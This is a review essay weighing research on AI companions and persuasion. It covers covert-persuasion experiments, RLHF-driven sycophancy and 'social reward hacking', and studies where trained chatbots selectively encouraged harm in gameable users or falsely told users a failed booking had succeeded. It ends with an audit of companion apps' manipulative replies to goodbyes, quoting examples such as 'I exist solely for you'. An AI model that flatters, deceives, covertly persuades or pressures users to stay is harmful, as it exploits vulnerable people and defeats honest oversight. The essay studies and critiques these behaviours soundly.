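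Rosenberg writes as an advocate who wants companies or governments to restrict or ban these loops and the storage of data about which tactics work on whom. Most of his argument concerns what such systems could do, and he does not show that any existing companion does it. The thermostat comparison also makes the task look too easy. A thermometer measures temperature directly, but a chatbot has to infer a person's opinion from what she types, and people sometimes pretend to agree just to end an argument.

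### How persuasive is AI when the user doesn't know it?

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether AI is unusually persuasive. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

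The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about a neutral subject.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
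| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

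The AI seems to have had an advantage mainly because it provided more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt or how much they enjoyed the chat.

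This result doesn't fit well with Rosenberg's account. The slowed-down AI could still read each answer and adjust its next message, and its conversations had about as many exchanges as before, but it only equalled the best humans. Human persuaders also adjust, so feedback may well help both, but the experiment gives no sign that the AI was better at adjusting.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. But when the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could not detect any effect of the AI on a new donation.

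### Does influence grow with the relationship?

The persuaders in those studies were all strangers, so the studies don't show what happens as a user gets to know a chatbot. Velez and colleagues came closer to testing this by having participants use a new assistant for four weeks before the experiment started. They built the assistant themselves, with web search, voice and a choice of two language models, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used another assistant could bring over a document describing their preferences. Over the four weeks, average trust in the new assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

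The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks, and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations with their assistant. One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when it fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same assistant without these instructions. At the end, people in one of these two groups also each had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

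Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. These effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, although the more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small one. The open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100, which is very close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found with different people and topics.

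The covert assistant had few chances to influence users' views on basic income, which came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it is relevant to everyday subjects like work and money, and because few people have firm opinions about it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone. By the end, 40% still had not encountered it.

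The rarity of these arguments doesn't fully explain their small effect. The secret instructions raised the share of people who received at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for people who received the arguments because of the instructions, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words mentioning basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. But people whose earlier chats offered more openings received over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, and they were no more persuaded.

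Timing probably accounts for some of the difference between 1 and 21 points. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, when it should be strongest, whereas a covert argument might have appeared weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations gave the AI an opening to raise the topic within a day of that survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. The researchers caution that this comparison is not causal, because it depends on what people chose to talk about. They also cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so we don't know how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

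Participants partly noticed the manipulation. On a five-point scale, those with the covert assistant rated it a little over a tenth of a point more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them than the control group rated theirs. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they trusted it about as much as the control group trusted theirs and sent a similar number of messages. A company that manipulated its users more forcefully might therefore lose some of them.

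The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that influence grew with the relationship over the eight weeks. The covert effect was larger among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand (0.060 standard deviations) than among those who had not (0.021), as would be expected if trust makes people easier to influence. But this difference could easily be due to chance, because the study had enough people to detect a small average effect but too few to compare small effects between groups with much precision.

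### The missing experiment

Neither experiment involved a companion the user was already attached to. Hackenburg and colleagues studied short conversations with strangers, and Velez and colleagues studied an assistant that people were paid to use. Both groups were also mainly interested in politics. A companion is more likely to influence decisions about the user's own life, such as whether to buy a subscription, stay up another hour or cancel a visit to a sister. It may also have frequent chances to do so, because the user talks about these things all the time.

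Attachment could make such influence much stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that their AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against a persuader the audience already trusts. Attachment could also make manipulation backfire, since someone who catches a beloved companion steering her for profit might feel more betrayed than someone who catches a search tool doing the same.

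It is difficult to study whether immersion makes people easier to manipulate. Researchers can randomly assign people to use a companion, but they can't randomly assign them to become attached to it. If they recruit people who are already attached, those people may differ from others in loneliness, age or other ways. Researchers could instead recruit existing users and randomly vary what their companion says. But an experiment that tried to exploit a lonely person's attachment would be hard to justify, and the results of a harmless version might not apply to harmful manipulation.

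Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a more general "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues summarised experiments on persuasion as showing that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. Four months later, Hackenburg and colleagues had evidence of AI persuading people more effectively than experts.

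Bengio and colleagues also place "influence and manipulation" under malicious use and treat risks to human autonomy separately, as a systemic risk. That division works well for a propagandist using a chatbot, but less well for a companion that exploits a lonely user because of how its training turned out, since that can happen without anyone intending harm.

### Do users just play along?

Perhaps all of this underestimates users. Most know they are talking to a machine, and many say they are pretending. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea using the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. When children play doctors, they might pretend a cup is a stethoscope. Walton calls such an object a prop, and argues that novels and films are props for similar games of make-believe. Someone watching a horror film about snakes can feel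 something very like fear without believing a snake is in the room.

For Voinea and colleagues, a chatbot's text is a prop that responds. Dana and the model invent the hut together, and her affection for Tomas doesn't require a false belief about him. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, add that users may imagine what a character does while they are away, as when Dana, at work, pictures Tomas chopping wood. This explanation is more charitable than the ELIZA effect because it doesn't treat users as deluded. It also fits what some of them report. One woman compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels, and another said she didn't believe her AI boyfriend was real but that "the effects that he has on my life are real".

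The main weakness of the objection, as the second woman's remark suggests, is that a machine can influence people who know it is a machine. Participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment knew they were using a chatbot, and the open conversation still moved them by 21 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Fiction may even lower people's guard, according to Voinea and colleagues, because readers absorbed in a story are more willing to adopt its point of view.

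Conversations with chatbots also mix fiction with fact. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) argues that a chatbot's output has meaning only within a game of make-believe, but that people can still learn about the real world from it. If so, they can also pick up falsehoods. Gold and Dana's savings are real even though Tomas is imaginary. Roberts similarly warns that a friendly fictional character can discuss today's news and persuade users of things that are false.

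Voinea and colleagues call the fiction of AI companions "leaky". A novel's chapter headings remind readers that they are in a story, whereas a companion usually appears in what looks like an ordinary messaging app and can bring up real events in the user's life. Character.AI warns users that everything its characters say is made up, but users may easily forget a permanent warning in the middle of a conversation. Voinea and colleagues think most users can probably still keep the story separate from their lives, so the concern is mainly about those who can't.

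Some users may not be pretending. Henry Shevlin's *All too human? Identifying and mitigating ethical risks of Social AI* distinguishes "ironic" anthropomorphism, which a person wouldn't defend as literally true, from "unironic" anthropomorphism, which they would. He thinks many reports from users of the companion app Replika sound unironic, including one man's claim that the relationship was as real as his marriage. Shevlin also cites a survey in which two-thirds of respondents agreed at least partly that ChatGPT was conscious. Such statements are hard to interpret, since people also grieve for fictional characters on television. Shevlin accepts that users' attitudes may fall anywhere between playful pretence and complete sincerity.

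He also grants that pretence offers some protection. A user who thinks of Replika as an interactive video game is probably less likely to put it before her friends than one who thinks it loves her. In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, Friend and Goffin consider the make-believe account alongside critics' fears of emotional dependency and exploitation. The account is compatible with those fears, because people can spend too much on a game even when they know it is one.

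A user who plays along also gives only limited consent. Dana may enjoy being frightened, flattered or even guilt-tripped in a story about a mountain hut, but she can know that Tomas is fictional without knowing whether the company has trained him to sell her things.

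## Why would a chatbot manipulate users without being told to?

A company could end up with a manipulative chatbot without deciding to make one. Companies train chatbots partly on what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them. If people rate flattering or pressuring replies above honest ones, training can make those replies more common. Some companies may also manipulate users on purpose, but that is a separate problem with different evidence and remedies.

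### From ratings to behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of good replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, the developer's system rates them, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely.

People can't rate every reply this takes, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would say. In a common method, people see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score, and developers adjust it until the chosen replies tend to score higher. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the scores into a prediction:

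probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives two replies equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%, and if the first scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose Dana tells her chatbot, Tomas, that her sister forgot her birthday. Tomas could suggest phoning her sister, or it could say, "You deserve someone who remembers. I would never forget." If raters tend to prefer the second kind of reply, the reward model will score it higher, and the chatbot will learn to produce it. This training doesn't measure how the reply later affects Dana's relationship with her sister.

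*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out mathematically when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. Training will initially push the model towards endorsing a user's stated belief if, among the replies it might already give, those that endorse the belief have a higher average reward than those that don't. Raters who are biased towards agreement can create such a gap. In the paper's computational experiments, gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

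Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to relationships and describes "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social and relational cues to change what a user wants or believes, in ways that increase its short-term reward but harm the user's long-term psychological well-being. The reward could be a longer conversation, more personal information or a better rating. Kirk and colleagues worry most about cases that neither the system nor the user intends, since people can at least recognise a scammer as a threat.

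### Why a model might single out a few users

Training a chatbot on user approval could fail to protect a minority of users from manipulation, even though most people dislike it when it is obvious. In an example with invented numbers, 70% of all users approve of an honest reply. A manipulative reply wins approval from 95% of susceptible users, who are 2% of the total, but from only 20% of everyone else.

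| Policy | Calculation | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.70 for everyone | 0.700 |
| Always manipulative | 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.20 | 0.215 |
| Manipulative only with susceptible users | 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.70 | 0.705 |

The selective policy scores highest, although 98% of its conversations are honest. Someone who read 20 of them at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. The company's approval figures would also go up, so the new model would look like a slight improvement.

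However, the gain is only half a percentage point, and it depends on recognising susceptible users accurately. If *p* is the probability that a user is susceptible, a manipulative reply has an expected approval of 0.95*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*), which is higher than 0.70 only if *p* is above two-thirds. Since just one user in 50 is susceptible, the model would need strong clues to identify them. A chatbot that remembers what people confide is more likely to have such clues. Training could also miss such a small gain if the ratings are noisy.

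### Experiments with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce a selective policy. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate users' feedback. They repeatedly trained the chatbot towards the conversations with the best feedback and away from those with the worst.

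In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. "Gameable" users gave good feedback when the chatbot encouraged the behaviour, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot also received a short description of each user, which might suggest that the person was gullible or overdependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still advising the others appropriately. The effect persisted when gameable users were no longer described as gullible.

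In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

Adding ordinary safety data also did little for the therapy chatbot, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were gameable, the therapy chatbot scored about the same on them as the original model.

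The main weakness of the study is that the researchers decided how gameable users would react. It shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use. Williams and colleagues respond that a small minority would be enough. They also got harmful behaviour from other models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although all are small and old by today's standards.

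Later work has reproduced the effect but made it look less inevitable. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three settings adapted from the 2024 study. Half the simulated users were gameable. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when acting as a general chatbot that gave advice about a risky new behaviour (+0.81) or answered political questions (+0.72).

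In the advice setting, one trained model encouraged a 23-year-old who wanted to stay thin for a modelling career to try smoking, saying "I think you'd be a fool not to try". It told a more cautious user, a stressed new parent, to consider seeing a healthcare provider.

The two settings gave the chatbot different ways to recognise a gameable user. The therapy chatbot had instructions to act as a therapist and a description that explicitly called the user vulnerable. The advice chatbot had to infer this from the user's writing, such as a tone that sought validation. When Eshuijs and colleagues added a therapist role and explicit descriptions to the advice setting, and removed the differences in writing style, the results came close to those in the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings but also to exploit subtle cues better. The subtle cues are probably more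 relevant to real chatbots, since users rarely say that they are easy to manipulate.

Safety training reduced exploitation in the therapy setting. Two models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while safety-trained models of the same size did so very little. One explanation is that training on user feedback can only reinforce replies that a model already writes occasionally, so if the model almost never encourages drug use, there is little to reinforce. But one mid-sized model began with no selective exploitation and still ended up worse than two smaller ones. These users were simulated too, and the model that supplied their feedback often disagreed with a second model about what feedback to give.

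In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested a newer, 30-billion-parameter model. They rewarded it for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI and for answering sceptical users sensibly. The model learned to treat the two groups differently, but this is weak evidence that manipulation would arise by accident, because the researchers had built the incentive into the reward. Micah Carroll also co-led the 2024 study, so the 2026 study isn't an independent replication.

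The experiment is more informative about detection. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's written reasoning rarely explained why it corrected some users and not others. The researchers also left the model unchanged and had a second AI rewrite its instructions to increase the reward. The rewritten instructions usually described the strategy openly, and deleting those lines reduced the behaviour. A company could use this method to look for flaws in a reward before training a chatbot on it.

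### Training on real users' approval

Companies have also trained chatbots on feedback from real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta built a reward model to predict which replies would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users add to about one message in a thousand. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety and tested three versions of the Meta AI chatbot, each on at least a million prompts. The version with the most weight on Love reactions received 28% more of them than the version with none, with the biggest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell.

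The chatbot became more cheerful, but it also started saying goodbye too much. Users often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model gave farewells high scores. The proportion of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye repeatedly. This is reward hacking but hardly manipulation, and it would tend to shorten conversations. The side effects of training on approval therefore depend on which sign of approval a company chooses.

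The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model, fully released on April 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

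Before the release, a small group of users had tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it anyway. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

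This is the closest thing to a real-world demonstration that training on approval can go wrong. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The model also flattered users in general, whereas the simulated chatbots singled out a vulnerable minority.

### Do users prefer the flattering model?

Approval rewards sycophancy only if people like it even when it serves them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first found that, on average, 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than humans did.

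The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models still endorsed their actions 51% of the time. A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including deception and forgery, and the models endorsed those acts 47% of the time.

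Three experiments with 2,405 US participants then tested the effects of supportive replies. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a supportive or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's average ratings were after supportive replies than after critical ones, on a scale from 1 to 7.

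| Experiment | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, in a live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar advice. They also trusted the flattering AI 6 to 9% more, and many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

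A warm, human-like tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Labelling the reply as AI-written didn't either, although people said they trusted it less than a reply they thought a human had written. This suggests that sycophancy can influence people without any immersion or personal bond.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as support. We can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right. After a single session, participants said that they would return, but they may not have done so. Still, the study provides good evidence that people can give higher ratings to advice that leaves them less willing to apologise. It doesn't show that training on ratings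 made the 11 models sycophantic.

### When the company wants it

A company may also have reasons to encourage attachment deliberately. A subscription app earns money as long as users don't cancel. Long conversations help the company only if they make people renew, and it has to pay for the computing power they use. An app that shows adverts gains more directly from the time users spend on it, and one that sells data gains when users reveal more about themselves.

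*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which companion companies can profit by prolonging the loneliness they promise to relieve. Muldoon and Parke accept that the interests of companies and users partly coincide, because people will pay for a service they value. They think those interests conflict when a company keeps users by deepening an attachment that is bad for them. They also cite a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots, over 90% of which sold user data to third parties.

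This argument is about incentives and doesn't show how often companies act on them. Heavy use doesn't show that either. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that people spent four times as long with Character.AI as with ChatGPT, but role-play naturally takes longer than looking something up.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, measured by how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them when they did (depth). After the public launch in July 2024, the team compared eight new versions with earlier ones in week-long randomised tests. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

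The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies partly by how engaging they were. Meta considered users' reactions too noisy to be the main reward, but it used predictions of whether a user would write again within ten minutes to help select training examples. This case falls between accident and design, because Meta chose engagement as the goal but let training determine how the model would increase it. The results don't show manipulation, since the characters also became much better at following instructions and people may simply have enjoyed them more.

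In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulate how training a chatbot for engagement could go wrong. In their model, comforting a lonely user helps briefly, but repeated comfort adds to a hidden harm. A system trained for engagement keeps giving quick relief without making the user less lonely. The simulation assumes that comfort is harmful in the long run, so it illustrates the worry but is not evidence that real companions have this effect.

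The most direct way for a developer to make a chatbot manipulative is to write the behaviour into its persona. xAI, for example, instructed one of its companions to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". The developer asked for the emotional pressure, so training on ratings isn't needed to explain it. Some users may enjoy a jealous character, but the same instruction could make a lonely user feel guilty about seeing friends.

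Instructions can lead a chatbot to manipulate users' emotions without mentioning emotion. *CogManip* (2026) gave the model DeepSeek-V3.2 hidden goals, such as keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent. The model tended to shift towards emotional control, which weakened users' autonomy and resistance. However, *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that rates of manipulation varied widely between tasks, and that the most extreme rates occurred only when instructions explicitly permitted manipulation. Ordinary chatbots don't usually have such instructions, and the paper concludes that the behaviours it documented are unlikely to do much harm in the near term.

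Whether manipulation is accidental or designed affects how developers can fix it. A developer can quickly delete an instruction to act jealous, but correcting a behavior that a model learned from millions of ratings may require changing the reward and training the model further. The learned behavior may also be harder to find, because there is no written instruction for it.

### Is manipulation bad for business?

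Companies also have reasons to avoid manipulation. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, people with a covertly persuasive assistant were less willing to recommend it. Manipulative goodbyes can also drive users away from a companion app.

Even a company that cares only about engagement can reduce it by optimizing a chatbot too hard for a reward model's scores. The replies of one of Meta's character models scored higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on messages from real users. But when people used the new model, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

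These consequences mostly discourage manipulation that users notice or dislike. Cheng and colleagues' participants liked the flattering model and often thought it was objective, so they had no reason to complain. In the invented example, 98% of users receive honest replies and nearly all the others are pleased with theirs. OpenAI's update was easier to catch because its flattery was widespread.

To fix this, OpenAI proposed giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That makes sense, since early ratings can overstate lasting approval, and it should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But it wouldn't necessarily protect someone like Dana if she stopped seeing her sister, came to rely on Tomas and remained satisfied with him.

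## What do companion apps do when users try to leave?

A user can leave a chatbot by just closing the app, but many people say goodbye first, as they would to a friend, and this gives the chatbot one more chance to reply. A company that earns more from longer conversations has a reason to use that reply to keep the user talking.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp, studied the moments when users try to leave companion apps in a 2025 working paper. De Freitas's summary of the work for an April 2026 talk, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), gave no revised figures. Other researchers were still citing the working paper as a preprint that September.

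According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), about 11% to 20% of users say goodbye before leaving, depending on the data set, and on some apps over half do after longer conversations. The researchers have also put the overall figure higher, at nearly a quarter. By either estimate, most people leave without saying goodbye, so a manipulative reply to a goodbye can't affect them. But it can reach many of the people who have been chatting longest, who may also be the most absorbed.

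### Six ways to answer a goodbye

The researchers then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. A GPT model played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two people judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they agreed closely.

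The project's audit examined real chatbot replies to scripted goodbyes. Nobody was trying to leave, although some descriptions of the audit mention 1,200 "real farewells".

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Their shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
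| Emotional neglect: leaving will hurt the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond: the user owes an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out: staying will bring a reward | The chatbot mentions a selfie and asks if the user wants to see it | 16% |
| Restraint: the user needs permission to go | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm and adds, "No, you're not going" | 13% |
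| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

PolyBuzz had the highest share of replies judged manipulative (59%), followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish had none. The widely quoted average of 37.4% covers only the other five apps (374 of 1,000 replies). Including Flourish lowers it to 31.2% of 1,200 replies.

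These rates depend on what counts as manipulation. "You're leaving already?" is something a polite host might say, and De Freitas himself told the Harvard Gazette that people sometimes say goodbye ten times before they go. If this tactic didn't count as manipulation, about a quarter of the five apps' replies would still be manipulative.

The rates also depend on which characters the researchers tested. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they randomly picked popular characters from those shown on the screen. A character written as a possessive vampire will probably object to a goodbye because possessive vampires do that in fiction. The researchers can't tell from the audit whether an objection comes from the character's role, a company's hidden instructions or training that rewarded long conversations, and they say it is still unclear how the behaviour arises.

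Flourish is a well-being app whose chatbot, Sunnie, has brief conversations with users and suggests ways of coping. It uses badges and streaks to encourage people to come back, but it let them go when they said goodbye, which shows that a friendly chatbot doesn't have to pressure people to stay. The researchers think Flourish behaves differently because of its purpose, which is plausible, but a single app isn't enough to test the idea. De Freitas also co-authored *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of Flourish with 486 students, so he has worked with the app that came out best.

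### How "14 times" adds up

The audit couldn't show whether these replies work on people, so the researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 adults. They paid each person $3 to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a GPT-4 chatbot that imitated the style of popular companion apps. Participants then had to send one of three goodbyes. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply, which was either a kind farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. They received a small bonus for any extra time, but the researchers didn't tell them about it beforehand.

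The table gives the averages for what people did after Jessie's reply.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five tactics tested in the experiment increased all three measures. The Harvard Gazette reported that all six tactics from the audit worked, but the experiment did not test the sixth, which was to ignore the user's goodbye.

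The project is best known for finding that manipulative goodbyes can increase engagement "up to 14 times". This figure applies only to the number of messages and only to the strongest tactic, in which Jessie replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received this reply sent 3.60 messages on average instead of 0.23, nearly 16 times as many. The "14 times" seems to refer to the increase of 3.37 messages, which is about 14.7 times the original 0.23. By the same calculation, time increased about fivefold and words about sixfold.

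The multiple is so large because people who received a kind farewell sent an average of only 0.23 more messages, which means at least three-quarters of them sent none. The strongest tactic added a little over three messages, 82 seconds and 15 words. The messages averaged fewer than five words each, and a typical one was "Sure what is it?"

The comparison may also exaggerate how much of this was due to manipulation. The kind farewell closed the conversation, while all the manipulative replies gave the user something to answer. If Dana said goodnight and Tomas asked what she was having for breakfast, she might well reply, but few people would call his question manipulative. The experiment would have been more informative if some participants had received a harmless question like this.

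### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how enjoyable it had seemed to continue. The researchers used mediation analysis to test whether a message changed a feeling and whether that feeling predicted what people did.

Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed to hear "one more thing". For all five tactics, anger helped to explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they spent more time, which suggests they sent quick retorts rather than arguing at length. For example, one person replied to the restraint message with "Are you threatening me?"

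Enjoyment didn't explain the effect, which matters because someone who stays a little longer for fun is not obviously being manipulated. Guilt didn't explain it either. The researchers had doubted it would, since people seldom feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes ago.

The result for guilt fits poorly with De Freitas's later theory of "caregiving-system capture", in which a companion's apparent distress makes users feel responsible for it. He presents the audit and the experiments as direct evidence for this theory, but the message that best fits it, in which Jessie begged the user not to leave, had the weakest effect of the five on every measure. The theory could still be right about people who have a real bond with a companion, because the experiment didn't include any.

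The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, 50 for each tactic. About 75% of the people repeated that they wanted to leave, so much of the extra engagement came from people who were still trying to say goodbye. One of them offered to come back after 8 p.m., and another told Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol". Around 43% of the 250 were polite, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively. A person could be counted in more than one category.

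Many people were polite even when Jessie was unpleasant. In the conversations the researchers read, 54% of people were polite after the begging message and 44% after the restraint message. The researchers had not asked participants to rate how polite they felt they had to be, so the mediation analysis couldn't measure how much politeness contributed. It may have mattered more than guilt, since people can feel that it is rude to leave a question unanswered without feeling guilty.

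### Does a longer conversation make it harder to leave?

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the promise of "one more thing" worked about equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. This suggests that the tactic doesn't need a relationship to work, but both conversations were too short to show much about what a relationship would add.

People who received the promise rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 50 to 52 for those who received a neutral farewell. Enjoyment ratings were almost the same. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, this is good evidence that the promise makes people more curious without making the conversation seem more enjoyable.

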